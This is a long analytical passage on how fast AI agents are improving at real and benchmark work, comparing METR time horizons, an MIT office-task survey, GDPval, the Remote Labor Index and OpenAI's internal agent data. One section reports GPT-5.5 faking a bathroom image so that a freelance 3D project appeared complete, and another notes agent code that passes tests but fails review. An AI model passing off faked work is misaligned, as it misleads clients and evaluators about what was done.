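On METR's tasks, an agent's success rate drops steeply as tasks get longer. In the MIT survey, making a task ten times longer lowers the log-odds of success by only 0.27. Near the average success rate of 60%, that is a drop of 6.6 percentage points, so a model does almost as well on a five-hour task as on a half-hour one. After the researchers adjusted for differences between raters, occupations and models, the slope was flatter, between −0.17 and −0.25.

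The pattern varies across O\*NET's 22 job families, or groups of occupations. Success ranged from 49.8% in legal work to 69.0% in installation, maintenance and repair, where the survey covered only the parts of the job that involve text. In half the families, success fell measurably with duration, with slopes from −0.14 in office support to −0.39 in personal care. In the other half, the slope was indistinguishable from zero. Some of those families had few ratings, with only 175 for farming, fishing and forestry, so the survey could easily have missed a real slope.

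Newer models did better on tasks of every length. The curve relating performance to task length moved up with almost no change in slope, which was −0.27 for leading models from 2023 and 2024 and −0.28 for those from 2025. Larger models, by contrast, had their greatest advantage over smaller ones on short tasks.

For the best models of each quarter, Mertens and colleagues estimate a slope of −0.31 and a gain of 0.41 log-odds per year. The next table shows the success rates that their fitted trend implies; the last two dates are extrapolations. For comparison, the final column applies METR's logistic curve to the two horizons that tdo reported for GPT-5 in August 2025.

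| Human time | July 2024 | July 2025 | December 2026 | January 2030 | GPT-5 on METR's tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 minutes | 68% | 76% | 85% | 95% | 89% |
| 1.5 hours | 61% | 70% | 81% | 94% | 58% |
| 24 hours | 52% | 62% | 75% | 91% | 13% |

Mertens and colleagues project that by 2030 models will succeed on most of these tasks 88–97% of the time. They project 85–96% for work as good as an average worker's and 78–91% for better work. They regard these figures as upper bounds because growth in computing power may slow. But the newest model they tested came out in August 2025, and other measures of AI progress have shown no slowdown since then. If office work has followed the same course, the projections could be too low.

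### Eleven years or two

A rise from 10% to 90% success is a gain of 4.39 log-odds (ln(0.9/0.1) − ln(0.1/0.9)). How long that takes depends on how steep the curve of success rate against task length is, and on how fast it moves towards longer tasks. In the MIT data, the length of task that models can do at a given success rate doubles every 2.7 months, compared with 3.6 months currently in METR's data. But success on tasks of any given length rises far more slowly in the MIT data, because the curve is much flatter.

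Doubling the length of a task hardly makes it harder for the models in the MIT survey. With a slope of −0.31, it lowers the log-odds of success by only 0.31 × log₁₀(2) ≈ 0.09. A model's feasible task length therefore doubles when its success rate rises by only about two percentage points. On METR's tasks, the same doubling requires a much larger improvement.

| | MIT's job tasks | METR's tasks, slope from Mertens and colleagues | METR's tasks, slope from GPT-5's horizons |
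|---|---|---|---|
| Fall in log-odds per tenfold increase in duration | 0.31 | 1.08 | 1.88 |
| Doubling time of task length | 2.7 months | 3.6 months | 3.6 months |
| Log-odds gained per year | 0.41 | 1.08 | 1.88 |
| Time from 10% to 90% success | 10.7 years | 4.1 years | 2.3 years |

The two slopes for METR's tasks probably differ because the first was fitted to many models at once. Mixing weak and strong models flattens the curve, so GPT-5's own slope better shows how fast one model's success declines. For the MIT tasks, the overall slope of −0.27 would give about 12 years, but the 2.7-month doubling time should be used with the leading models' steeper slope.

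The comparison also mixes periods, since the MIT trend ends in 2025 and METR's doubling time is from late 2026. METR's earlier estimate for models since 2024, a doubling every 89 days, would shorten the rise on its tasks to 1.9 years. If progress on office tasks has since sped up 1.9-fold, as Anthropic's internal index did, the rise from 10% to 90% on those tasks would take under six years, still two to three times as long as on METR's tasks.

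At the start of the MIT trend in spring 2024, estimated success rates ranged from 44% on the longest tasks to 67% on the shortest, and few tasks started near 10%. A rise from 60% to 90% would take 4.4 years at the MIT pace and about one year at the pace of METR's tasks. If the MIT trend continues, the firm in the earlier delegation example, which stops checking work at a 98.4% success rate, would stop checking 1.5-hour tasks in 2033.

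Mertens and colleagues prefer to measure progress by the change in success rates, because a flat curve makes doubling times look impressive even when little has changed. In their results, for example, superior work has a shorter doubling time than sufficient work (1.6 months versus 2.7), but its failure rate takes longer to halve (3.2 to 4.5 years versus 2.2 to 2.8).

"Sudden" is also relative here, since a worker might well call a change over a few years gradual. MIT FutureTech's *New MIT research overturns prior view* (2026), which announced an earlier version of the study, describes METR's results as a surge from almost no success to almost constant success "in just a few years".

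### Why the slopes differ

The researchers tested several explanations for the gap between their slope and METR's. METR's collection includes tasks that take seconds, which models almost always complete, but removing the shortest ones changed its slope only from −1.08 to −0.99. Random errors in the raters' time estimates would flatten the researchers' own curve, but the typical estimate would have to be wrong by a factor of 5.5 to account for the whole difference. Fitting that curve to one model at a time did not make it much steeper either.

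They think it more likely that the work differs, and they propose a version of the chain of steps. Suppose the number of critical steps in a task is proportional to T^γ, where T is the time the task takes a person, and an error in any one of those steps ruins the result. If γ is 1, a task ten times as long has ten times as many critical steps. If γ is 0.3, it has only about twice as many, so the success rate falls much more slowly as tasks get longer. A report on 20 suppliers takes longer to write than a report on two, but a weak paragraph about one supplier does not spoil the other 19, whereas a single mistake in a computer program can stop the whole program from working.

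However, the slope for computer and mathematical jobs in the survey was −0.29, about the same as for office work in general. If the field explained the difference, their results should have been closer to METR's. So the form of the test probably matters too. METR's agents have to produce something that works, while the models in the survey only had to write text that a reader would accept.

The 700-word limit may be part of the reason. Architects and engineers said their tasks took 21 hours on average, and a page or two of text probably can't contain all that work. Mertens and colleagues argue that the limit should hurt models most on long tasks, which would make the curve steeper. They also note that 84% of answers were under 600 words. But if raters estimated the time for the whole job and then judged only the written part, the hours would be a poor measure of how hard that part was to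 write.

### What a flat average can hide

The averages alone are not enough to support the conclusion Mertens and colleagues draw from the flat curve, that AI is less likely to take individual workers by surprise. The average success rate on 1.5-hour tasks rose from about 60% to 71% between spring 2024 and late summer 2025. This could mean that the models became 11 percentage points more reliable at every task, or that they suddenly learned to do 11 tasks in every 100. In the second case, people who do one of those 11 tasks would see a complete change.

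Sudden changes on individual tasks could also produce the full gradual rise. If each task switched from certain failure to certain success on its own date, and those dates were spread widely enough, the average success rate would still take 10.7 years to go from 10% to 90%. It could also vary just as little with task duration, provided that long tasks switched only slightly later than short ones. These separate jumps would then appear as a parallel upward shift in success rates across task durations.

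Telling the two cases apart would require repeated attempts, but the MIT survey collected only one answer from each model it assigned to a scenario. METR found that GPT-5's performance was very uneven across software tasks. If office tasks are similar, averages hide many tasks that models can already do reliably and many that they cannot do at all.

Task duration also explains very little of the variation in the survey's ratings. Pseudo-R², a common measure of how well a statistical model fits, is 0 when the model predicts no better than the overall average and 1 when it predicts perfectly. For the leading AI models, duration and release date together gave a pseudo-R² of only 0.017. Almost all the variation therefore came from something else, such as the content of the task, the choice of AI model or the rater's taste. A wave could be moving through these tasks in an order that has little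 to do with how long they take.

In the survey, newer models improved by similar amounts in most job families. This rules out a wave in which a large group of occupations went from failure to success while the others did not improve. The comparison would not reveal a sudden change confined to a few tasks in each family.

Errors by raters could hide sudden changes too. Suppose raters accept 80% of adequate answers and 40% of inadequate ones. A rise in true success from 10% to 90% would then appear as a rise from 44% to 76%. These error rates are made up, but some results suggest that the ratings are noisy. The study's estimates imply that, on a task of median length, large models succeeded 64% of the time and models with at most 100 billion parameters 56%. Even allowing for GPT-5-mini being among the smaller models, that 8-point gap is small, because the group also includes the one-billion-parameter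 model and the seven-billion-parameter Llama 2.

The survey included four attention checks, and the researchers excluded anyone who failed more than one. The estimated gain across all models was 0.41 log-odds per year among raters who passed all four checks and 0.34 among those who failed one. Careless rating may therefore make progress look somewhat slower than it is. The slope with duration was the same in both groups, so carelessness does not explain the flat curve.

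### Complete pieces of work

OpenAI's GDPval, which compares models' work with that of professionals, is closer to a real assignment. People with an average of 14 years' experience built its 1,320 tasks from their own work. Patwardhan and colleagues found in 2025 that scores were rising roughly in a straight line. GPT-4o, released in May 2024, matched or beat the professional in 13.7% of comparisons, according to BusinessGhana's *OpenAI says GPT 5 stacks up to humans*. The figure was 38.8% for GPT-5 and 70.9% for GPT-5.2, released in December 2025, according to Aigazine.

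OpenAI's models gained 25 points in the 15 months before GPT-5 and 32 in the four months after it. Part of this acceleration may come from the metric, because a small improvement in quality can turn many narrow losses into ties or wins when a model's work is almost as good as a professional's. But an employer choosing between the model's work and the professional's makes the same comparison.

Later results show that a new release can also be worse at such work than its predecessor. The testing company Artificial Analysis runs its own version, GDPval-AA v2, which ranks models with Elo ratings, the system used in chess. Artificial Analysis (2026) found that GPT-6 Astra scored about 45 points below its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, which means it would win about 44% of comparisons between them. But Astra was six points ahead on the company's general index. Astra took 24 turns per GDPval task and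 Sol took 45, so Astra may simply have put less work into each. *Claude Opus 5 is a workhorse* reports a similar mismatch, with Opus 5 more than 100 Elo points ahead of Claude Fable 5 on this test but only one point ahead on the general index. These ratings compare models with each other, so they do not show how far the newest ones have passed GDPval's professionals.

*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) sets a harder test, using projects that freelancers had already done. Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)* describes 240 of them, from architecture and animation to data analysis, which took a median of 11.5 hours of human work and cost a median of $200. Three people judge whether a reasonable client would accept the AI's version as at least as good as the freelancer's, and the majority decides.

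When the index came out in October 2025, the best agent succeeded on 2.5% of projects. Opus 4.5 later scored 3.75% and Opus 4.6 scored 4.17%. The difference was one project, although only Opus 4.6 could write a compiler for Linux. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports later scores of 6.3% for GPT-5.5, 8.3% for Claude Opus 4.8 and 15.8% for Fable 5. Import AI (2026) dates these results to July 2026 but gives Fable 5's score as 16.1%.

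The next table compares the pace of the three collections in log-odds. The last column assumes that each pace stays constant from 10% to 90%.

| | Earlier result | Later result | Log-odds gained per year | Time from 10% to 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIT survey, 1.5-hour tasks | about 60%, spring 2024 | just over 70%, summer 2025 | 0.41 | 10.7 years |
| GDPval | 13.7%, May 2024 | 70.9%, December 2025 | 1.7 | 2.5 years |
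| Remote Labor Index | 2.5%, October 2025 | 15.8%, July 2026 | about 3 | 1.5 years |

On complete pieces of work, the measured pace is much closer to that of METR's software tasks than to that of the MIT survey. Within the MIT data, models from 2025 outdid older ones by about 0.36 log-odds whether success meant a score of at least 7 or at least 8, and by 0.41 when it meant 9, so the higher standard is not enough to explain the difference. A more likely reason is that the survey allowed only a single written answer, so it missed much of what models gained from learning to use tools, handle files and correct their own work.

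The choice of models also affects the comparison. The figures for the other two benchmarks follow one leading model at each date, while the MIT trend averages up to ten, including small ones such as GPT-5-mini. Some of the gain on the Remote Labor Index also came from better elicitation. The first agents had a budget of $30 per project. In the newer tests, the budget was $50, or $150 for Fable 5, and the agents could operate more than 30 professional programs on a desktop computer. A second agent criticised each product until it approved the work or the budget ran out. The models alone must therefore have improved more slowly than the table suggests, but nobody has published how much these changes added.

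The Remote Labor Index and the MIT survey show AI improving at different rates, but in both, success depends little on how long a task takes a person. On the index's freelance projects, success does not fall as human time increases, and may even rise slightly, so the Center for AI Safety decided against calculating time horizons. Current models finish some digital art in minutes that would take a person hours, but still fail to transcribe music, which a skilled professional does quickly. Success can evidently rise rapidly over time even when it varies little with task length, so this weak link to length is poor evidence that AI will take over work gradually. GDPval is a partial exception, since models did somewhat worse on its longer tasks.

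The index also had judges compare pieces of AI-produced work with each other. Scale Labs reports that newer models were already doing steadily better in these comparisons while hardly any agent could satisfy a client. The comparisons did not show when complete successes would start to become more common.

Human judges are still essential for such measurements. The Center for AI Safety built an AI judge and adjusted it to match people's verdicts on older models. It ranked newer agents well but passed far too many of their projects, including 17.9% of GPT-5.5's, when people passed 6.3%. In one project, GPT-5.5 had used an image generator to fake a picture of a bathroom that its 3D model did not resemble, which a judge could notice only by opening the model. Automatic scores would have shown a much sharper jump than clients would have experienced.

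The large gap between scores on GDPval and the Remote Labor Index probably comes from how they describe the work. Windfall Trust's *Brief #1* points out that GDPval's instructions are detailed, while freelance briefs leave much unsaid. Brand and Burnham (2026), in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, consider the tasks in both too self-contained for a high score to mean that AI could do a whole job. The Remote Labor Index excludes any project that requires talking to the client, and the MIT survey gives the model all the information it needs in the first message.

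## Records of real work: how agents do outside benchmarks

In benchmarks such as GDPval and the Remote Labor Index, a model gets a complete brief and is graded only on its final output. At work, people often describe a job loosely, correct the agent partway through, and choose which jobs to give it. In 2026, OpenAI and Google published data on how often agents succeed at tasks their own staff delegate. At OpenAI, success rates have risen about as fast as on METR's tasks, but agents are reliable only on much shorter jobs than METR's time horizons suggest.

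### OpenAI's figures for its own researchers

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) covers the coding agents that the company's researchers use to write software, run experiments and fix technical problems. OpenAI used an AI classifier to judge whether agents had succeeded at the tasks researchers gave them, and grouped the tasks by the estimated time a person would need. From January to July, success rates generally rose in several of these groups, but over half of the successful tasks in the four-to-eight-hour group involved at least one human intervention.

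OpenAI's second post on the subject, in November, used a new method. The next table gives the share of tasks agents completed without human intervention, as reported in EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026). The last two rows are estimates, which assume that METR's logistic curve applies to this work and that the tasks in each group typically take 2.8 or 5.7 hours, the geometric midpoints.

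| | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Success on tasks of 2–4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| Success on tasks of 4–8 hours | 13% | 35% |
| Implied 50% horizon | 51 minutes | 2.2 hours |
| Implied 80% horizon | 13 minutes | 16 minutes |

Success rates rose by the equivalent of 1.8 log-odds a year on the shorter tasks and 2.2 on the longer ones. At that pace, going from 10% to 90% would take 2 to 2.5 years, which is close to the estimate for METR's tasks using GPT-5's slope (2.3 years) and much shorter than the 10.7 years in the MIT survey. OpenAI's researchers do mostly technical work, so the figures are weak evidence about fields like law or nursing. But they suggest that fast progress on METR's tasks was not just a product of artificial test conditions.

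The success rates are modest. In September, OpenAI announced that it had reached its goal of an automated "research intern", a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. A month later, its agents completed only about a third of four-to-eight-hour tasks unaided. This is consistent with the announcement, since the definition allows for human direction. If more than half of the successes on these tasks still involved help in October, agents and researchers together completed over 70% of the tasks. That is a rough guess because it combines figures from two methods, but a manager who is willing to step in would clearly get much more out of these agents than one who wants to leave them alone.

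Success also depends heavily on the kind of work. Between 1 August and 18 October, agents succeeded without help 79% of the time when they monitored training runs for problems, but only 25% of the time when they wrote code for inference and serving, the software that runs a finished model for its users. The gap is 2.4 log-odds, or 13 to 16 months of progress at the pace above. If both kinds of work improve at that pace, in a little over a year agents will be as dependable at writing inference code as they are at monitoring today. The work of engineers who write that code could then change quickly, even if the average over all tasks keeps rising steadily.

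### The effect of choosing what to delegate

OpenAI cautioned that researchers may have changed what they assign to agents, so the rise since March may partly reflect different tasks rather than better models. This effect could be large because success rates differ widely between kinds of task. Suppose researchers delegated only monitoring and inference code, with success rates fixed at 79% and 25%. If monitoring grew from 20% to 60% of the tasks, the overall success rate would rise from 36% to 57% even if the agents stayed the same. That increase is nearly as large as the actual one on two-to-four-hour tasks. OpenAI said monitoring did grow notably between January and August, but so did every other category of work.

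Changes in which tasks people delegate can also hide progress. Suppose a new model raises the success rate on easy tasks from 80% to 90% and on hard ones from 20% to 50%. Researchers who used to delegate only easy tasks now delegate equal numbers of both, so their overall success rate falls from 80% to 70%. OpenAI's researchers do seem to be getting more ambitious, since they increasingly delegate longer and higher-level tasks. Grouping tasks by duration corrects for part of this, but two three-hour tasks can differ greatly in difficulty. If people delegate a task only when the agent is good enough at it to make delegating worthwhile, the success rate on delegated work will tend to stay near that threshold, however much the agents improve.

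OpenAI's September figures are also uncertain because they exclude tasks whose outcome the classifier could not determine. If 40 of 100 tasks succeed, 30 fail and 30 are unclear, the reported rate is 57%, but the true rate could be anywhere from 40% to 70%. An AI judge can also be too generous, as the Center for AI Safety found with freelance projects.

A company could remove much of this uncertainty by saving a random sample of real requests, giving them to each new model, and having people check the results. Changes in what people delegate would then no longer affect the trend. But the sample would slowly become outdated, and saved requests cannot easily reproduce the corrections a researcher makes along the way.

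### Use has grown faster than success

Researchers' use of agents has changed much more abruptly than the agents' success rates. Before June 2026, agents at OpenAI ran for fewer total hours than the research staff worked. By mid-August, they did 3.1 eight-hour days of work for every day of human labour. At list prices, the median researcher used just over $600 worth of computing a day in mid-August and, according to EconoTimes, $2,400 a day in October. For researchers at the 90th percentile, the figure rose from about $7,000 to $23,000.

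Spending does not measure results, since an agent can run all night and produce nothing useful. OpenAI notes that the recent growth in its spending could reflect more activity, more expensive models, or changes in how the agents behave. But other records suggest that people have changed how they work. Researchers now post fewer requests in one of the main channels where they ask other teams for technical help, and OpenAI knows of no other human-run channel where requests have risen to make up for the drop. Attendance has also fallen at several teams' office hours for such questions, and one team has stopped holding them so that it can work on other improvements.

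Growth of this kind could occur if agents gradually need less supervision. A researcher who has time for 20 interventions a day can oversee ten tasks if each needs two interventions, but 40 if half of them need one and the rest need none. The researcher's output can therefore quadruple while the agents' success rate rises only moderately. OpenAI reports that more of its researchers now run four or more agents at once, which fits this explanation, although more computing power would have a similar effect.

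Faster work by agents does not speed up research by the same factor. OpenAI expects researchers to spend a growing share of their effort on the tasks that are hardest to automate, and it expects those tasks to become the main bottlenecks. The number of experiments per active experimenter reached a record in August, but the company's computing power had also grown significantly. High-level planning was still a tiny part of what the agents did.

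### Naam's comparison with benchmark horizons

The futurist and novelist Ramez Naam, who was sceptical of self-improving AI in *Where’s the “intelligence explosion”?* (2026), thinks these internal data contradict influential forecasts based on benchmarks. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* compares 80% time horizons on benchmarks with those on real work. For benchmarks, Naam estimates the horizon METR's tasks would give a model with a certain score on the Epoch Capabilities Index. For real work, he uses OpenAI's November data and similar data from Google's model card for Gemini 4 Argon.

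For the same models, the benchmark-based estimates are 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal horizon and 41 times as long as Google's. The horizons in the original *AI 2027* scenario are more than 110 times as long as either. Naam also estimates a horizon of 26.7 hours for the best models on 1 September, which is 133 times OpenAI's figure and 177 times Google's. These ratios imply internal 80% horizons of about 12 minutes at OpenAI and nine minutes at Google. Naam says the gap is widening, because OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly from June to October than expected from either the scenario or the benchmark trend.

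A rough check supports the lower ratios. OpenAI's success rates in the table above imply an 80% horizon of 16 minutes. METR's 50% horizon for GPT-6 Astra is about 40 hours. If the model has the same slope as GPT-5, its 80% horizon would be 7.3 hours, which is 27 times OpenAI's. At 50% success, METR's figure is 18 times OpenAI's.

The ratios above 100 are less convincing. With GPT-5's slope, a model with an 80% horizon of 26.7 hours would have a 50% horizon of 146 hours, far above METR's estimate for GPT-6 Astra. This supports an objection Naam responds to in an addendum, that the Epoch index might not be the ideal basis for the comparison. The index was not designed to measure task length, and converting it into hours means extending a relationship found in earlier, weaker models to stronger ones.

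Another objection is that Anthropic may be far ahead of OpenAI and Google, so data from those two companies would understate what the best agents can do. Naam points out that Anthropic has not released comparably detailed data. GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1 were only two points apart on the Epoch index, which gives little reason to expect a large gap between the companies' public models. Anthropic's unreleased models or its ways of using them could still be much better.

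The third objection is that some of the delegated tasks may have been impossible, which could change the result considerably. Benchmark designers try to choose tasks that a competent person can complete, but a researcher may ask an agent to fix a fault in someone else's system or to implement an idea that cannot work. If 15% of OpenAI's delegated tasks were impossible, agents would have succeeded on 54% of the feasible two-to-four-hour tasks and 41% of the feasible longer ones. The implied 80% horizon on feasible tasks would then be 33 minutes instead of 16. If 40% were impossible, it would be 2.4 hours. A human expert would also fail at impossible tasks, so a fair comparison requires knowing how often people would succeed at the same requests.

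The estimates of how long tasks take people may not be comparable either. METR times people who are new to each task, whereas a researcher at OpenAI usually knows the project already. If OpenAI's estimates assume this familiarity, and a newcomer would need three times as long, the company's horizons should be tripled for comparison with METR's. Combined with the adjustment for the 15% of tasks that are impossible, this would raise the 80% horizon from 16 minutes to about 100 minutes and shrink the 27-fold gap to about fourfold. Both adjustments are hypothetical, but neither is extreme, and nobody outside the companies has the data to rule them out.

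Whether the gap is widening depends partly on the chosen success rate. Between March and October, the implied 50% horizon at OpenAI grew 2.6-fold, somewhat less than the 3.8-fold growth of a horizon that doubles every 3.6 months. The implied 80% horizon grew by only about 30%, because success improved more on the longer tasks than on the shorter ones, which flattened the curve of success against task length. But the 80% result is sensitive to small changes in the data. If agents had succeeded on 32% of the longer tasks in October instead of 35%, the curve would have been steeper and the 80% horizon would have been 28 minutes, more than double March's. Lower success on long tasks should not raise the 80% horizon, so horizons estimated from only two groups of tasks are weak evidence about growth at 80%.

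### Code that passes tests and still isn't usable

Naam thinks benchmarks favour clear-cut tasks because software has to be able to score them. METR had tested the effect of automatic scoring in August 2025. It gave 18 real tasks from two large open-source projects to an agent running Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The projects' own maintainers had taken an average of 1.3 hours per task. The agent saw the same task descriptions as the maintainers, but not the tests used to score its code.

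The agent's code passed all the tests 38% of the time. METR's staff then reviewed one attempt on each of 15 tasks and found none that the project could accept as it stood. Four of these attempts had passed the tests, but all four included too few tests of their own. Three of the four had poor documentation, three broke the project's formatting rules, two had other flaws in code quality, and one had a functional error that the tests had missed.

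The tasks were not unusually hard. Claude 3.7 Sonnet has a 50% horizon of about an hour on METR's benchmark, so a 38% pass rate on somewhat longer tasks is roughly as expected. The difference came from judging the work by a stricter standard. With only 15 attempts, the agent's true rate of acceptable work could have been as high as 18%. But even that rate would reduce its 50% horizon on these tasks from about 43 minutes to 12, assuming the same slope as GPT-5. Stricter judgement could therefore account for a factor of at least three or four in the gap between benchmarks and real work. This part of the gap reflects a real weakness in the agents' work, unlike the part caused by impossible tasks.

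The result comes from one older model in a simple harness, tested on two mature projects with high standards. But newer tests still show the problem. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) links to a March 2026 note which found that maintainers would reject many of the AI-written solutions that pass SWE-bench's tests. The 80% scores of Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6 on SWE-bench Verified therefore overstate how often a maintainer could use their work unchanged.

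By the strict standard the agent achieved nothing, but a developer who started from its code might still have saved time. METR estimated that a person would need 26 minutes on average to finish each attempt that had passed the tests, about a third of the time the whole task had originally taken. Reading and understanding the code would reduce the saving, and there would be none if most attempts were useless and had to be reviewed anyway.

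Requirements compound like steps in a chain, so the share of an agent's work that is usable can stay low for a long time and then rise quickly. If code must meet five independent requirements, 3% of an agent's work is acceptable when it meets each one 50% of the time, 33% at 80% and 77% at 95%. A benchmark that tests only whether the code functions would miss most of this improvement. In METR's small sample, other flaws were about as common in code that passed the tests as in code that failed, so a higher test score would not have reliably shown that those flaws were becoming less common.

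Some of these flaws may be easy to fix. Developers can easily remind agents to write documentation, and METR suggests that better instructions or tools could have produced substantially better results. Other flaws may last longer because, as Newsroom America explains, reinforcement learning is harder to apply when success is ill-defined or takes a long time to confirm, such as when choosing a research direction. If AI judges become good enough to reward such work during training, the gap could close quickly.

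### Trials of developer productivity

Productivity trials measure how much time AI saves people, rather than whether an agent's work counts as a success. In METR's first trial, 16 experienced open-source developers worked on 246 tasks in projects they knew well. For each task, METR decided at random whether they could use AI tools, mostly from early 2025. The developers took 19% longer on tasks where AI was allowed, but estimated afterwards that it had made them 20% faster.

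This is a reason to be careful with another of OpenAI's findings. When OpenAI asked its researchers what they would give up to keep frontier coding agents, the median answer was 30% of their team's computing power or 40% of its staff, according to EconoTimes. If a team's output is proportional to its size, the staff figure implies that agents make each remaining person at least 1.67 times as productive. The researchers may well be right, because OpenAI's agents are far better than the tools in METR's trial, but people's impressions of their own speed are poor evidence for a particular figure.

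METR's later data suggest that newer models speed developers up substantially, but METR now considers this type of trial unreliable because some developers declined to take part or withheld certain tasks. They expected AI to speed up that work and did not want to do it without AI. Suppose AI saves 10% of the time on half of all tasks and 50% on the other half. If developers withhold the second half, the measured saving is 10%, when the true average for tasks of equal length is 30%. This selection makes AI look less useful than it is, whereas at OpenAI the choice of tasks could bias the success rate in either direction.

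Many developers now also run several agents at once, so the time between a task's start and finish no longer shows how much of the developer's time the task took. If three two-hour tasks run side by side, the developer finishes all three in two hours. METR is exploring other methods, such as automatically analyzing transcripts of agents' work.

Steady improvement would also have turned a slowdown into a speed-up at some point, and the two studies differ in their tools and participants, so the change does not by itself show a sudden gain in ability. It still matters a great deal for adoption, because developers have good reason to use a tool once it saves them even a little time. The problems that made METR's trial unreliable are also signs of this change, since developers who refuse to work without AI, even for a study, have come to depend on it.

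### Whether real work will catch up suddenly

The gap between benchmarks and real work can also be expressed as a delay. OpenAI's o3, released in April 2025, had a 50% horizon of about two hours on METR's tasks. Agents reached a similar level on OpenAI's delegated research tasks in October 2026, about 18 months later. The delay may have grown, since in March 2026 it was about 13 months, measured from the release of Claude 3.7 Sonnet. But METR's confidence intervals for the two models overlap, and the OpenAI estimates come from only two groups of tasks.

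If the delay stayed constant, real work would follow the same path as the benchmark, only later, with no jump. With a delay of 18 months, OpenAI's internal horizon would rise from about two hours in October 2026 to about 16 hours a year later. If the delay shrank to six months over that year, and METR's horizon kept doubling every 3.6 months, the internal horizon would instead reach more than 120 hours. People at work would see two years of progress in one year, even though METR's trend would not have changed.

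The delay could shrink if companies gave agents better access to employees' background knowledge, or found easy ways to check documentation and design as well as function. It could grow if developers continue to make most of their progress on problems that software can score. The published records are not yet enough to tell which is happening. EconoTimes reports success rates only for March and October, so the rise between them could have been steady or sudden. Naam follows OpenAI's internal horizon from June to October, which is too short a period to establish a trend. OpenAI's researchers may also have changed what they delegated in that time. Google's figures cannot extend the series because they come from a different company with different tasks.

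## Case reports: coding agents, software exploits and open mathematical problems

Individual cases can show when a change happened more precisely than OpenAI's success rates can. In the year from November 2025, programmers began to rely on coding agents, a model completed a whole simulated attack on a company network for the first time, and AI systems solved famous open problems in mathematics. Observers described each change as sudden, although they'd had plenty of warning from benchmark scores in mathematics, less in hacking and very little in coding.

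### Coding agents in November 2025

*Three LLM inflection points in twelve months* (Willison, 2026) dates the change in coding to the release of Claude Opus 4.5 on 24 November 2025. Willison, a programmer who maintains the database tool Datasette, did not use Claude Code every day before then because it needed so much correction that it didn't clearly save time. Opus 4.5 solved most everyday problems correctly on the first try. GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, released the same month, had a similar effect on OpenAI's coding agent, Codex. Willison and many others experimented with the agents over the December holidays and began using them for real work in January.

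Anthropic's system card for Opus 4.5 compares it with Opus 4.1, its direct predecessor, and with Sonnet 4.5, released a few weeks earlier. The last row of the table comes from METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) and uses METR's older set of tasks.

| | Opus 4.1 | Sonnet 4.5 | Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 74.5% | 77.2% | 80.9% |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 | 46.5% | 50.0% | 59.3% |
| MCP Atlas (using software tools) | 40.9% | 43.8% | 62.3% |
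| OSWorld (operating a computer) | 44.4% | 61.4% | 66.3% |
| 50% time horizon | 114 minutes | 122 minutes | 289 minutes |

Opus 4.5 beat Sonnet 4.5 by fewer than 20 of the 500 problems on SWE-bench Verified, a margin that did not suggest people were about to change how they worked. According to *Claude Does More With Fewer Tokens*, Opus 4.5 only matched GPT-5.1 and trailed Gemini 3 Pro on a general index of ten benchmarks. Its tool-use score and time horizon rose much more, though METR's confidence intervals for the horizons of Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5 overlap.

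METR's 80% horizon, which should be closer to what Willison means by dependable, did not improve. *Claude Opus 4.5 achieves 50% time horizon of around 4 hrs 49* quotes METR's figure of 27 minutes for Opus 4.5, similar to earlier models and below GPT-5.1-Codex-Max's 32 minutes. But a commenter there pointed out that Opus 4.5 solved about half of the tasks lasting four to 16 hours and only about a quarter of the tasks lasting two to four hours, most of which were in cybersecurity. A smooth curve fits these results badly. Many programmers would also never have given the model the kinds of task that lowered its 80% horizon.

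Small improvements at each step may explain why the agents suddenly seemed dependable. An early customer quoted in Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 4.5* saw 50% to 75% fewer errors when the model called tools or built software. If a session takes 100 tool calls and an older model gets 2% of them wrong, it finishes the session without an error 13% of the time. Halving the error rate raises this to 37%, and cutting it by three quarters raises it to 61%.

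Anthropic also cut the price of Opus to a third of the previous Opus model's and gave subscribers on its more expensive plans about as much use of Opus as they had had of Sonnet. It improved Claude Code's planning on the same day. These changes probably brought in users, but a lower price doesn't explain why Willison no longer had to correct most of the results, or why OpenAI's agent became dependable in the same month.

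Outside testers did not see November as a turning point. METR judged GPT-5.1-Codex-Max to be an incremental improvement, in line with the existing trend. Anthropic's launch announcement said that tasks nearly impossible for Sonnet 4.5 were now within reach, but companies often make such claims about new products. Looking back a year later, Willison thinks the claim was accurate. METR and Willison could both be right, since an ordinary improvement can be enough to make a model worth using.

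### Usage and revenue after November

If many programmers had the same experience as Willison, use of coding agents should have risen sharply from about January. Anthropic reported in February 2026 that weekly Claude Code users had doubled since 1 January and that the product's annualised revenue had more than doubled, to over $2.5 billion. An outside analysis had estimated that Claude Code wrote 4% of all public commits (saved changes to code) on GitHub, the main site for sharing software, double its share a month earlier.

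Records from open-source projects show a similar pattern, with a delay. Nesbitt (2026), in *A year of AI disclosure in critical packages*, found that the share of commits that declared help from AI rose from 0.08% in August 2025 to 4.92% in July 2026. The share rose sharply in February and March because of commits that named Claude Code as a co-author, which increased from 97 in December to 325 in January and 753 in February. Part of the increase could come from more programmers disclosing their use of AI, and the release of Opus 4.6 in February probably contributed too. The share of commits that agents made under their own names was about 0.4% at both the start and the end of the year, even though people were working with agents much more.

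Anthropic's revenue growth also accelerated. *An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026) reports that the company's annualised revenue grew from $1 billion to $9 billion during 2025, an average of 1.7-fold per quarter, then more than tripled in the first quarter of 2026. One explanation it considers is that coding agents reached a critical threshold around the time of Opus 4.5.

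Some of Anthropic's growth came from catching up with OpenAI, so You and Bye also track the two companies' combined revenue. It grew about 1.5-fold per quarter in 2025 and 1.8-fold in the first quarter of 2026, a much milder acceleration than Anthropic's own. Anthropic's growth has since slowed. Sacra's *Anthropic* gives quarterly revenue of $4.7 billion, $11.6 billion and $17.0 billion for the first three quarters of 2026, increases of 144% and then 47%. A burst of adoption after a threshold would look like this, and You and Bye note that OpenAI's revenue followed a similar path after ChatGPT launched.

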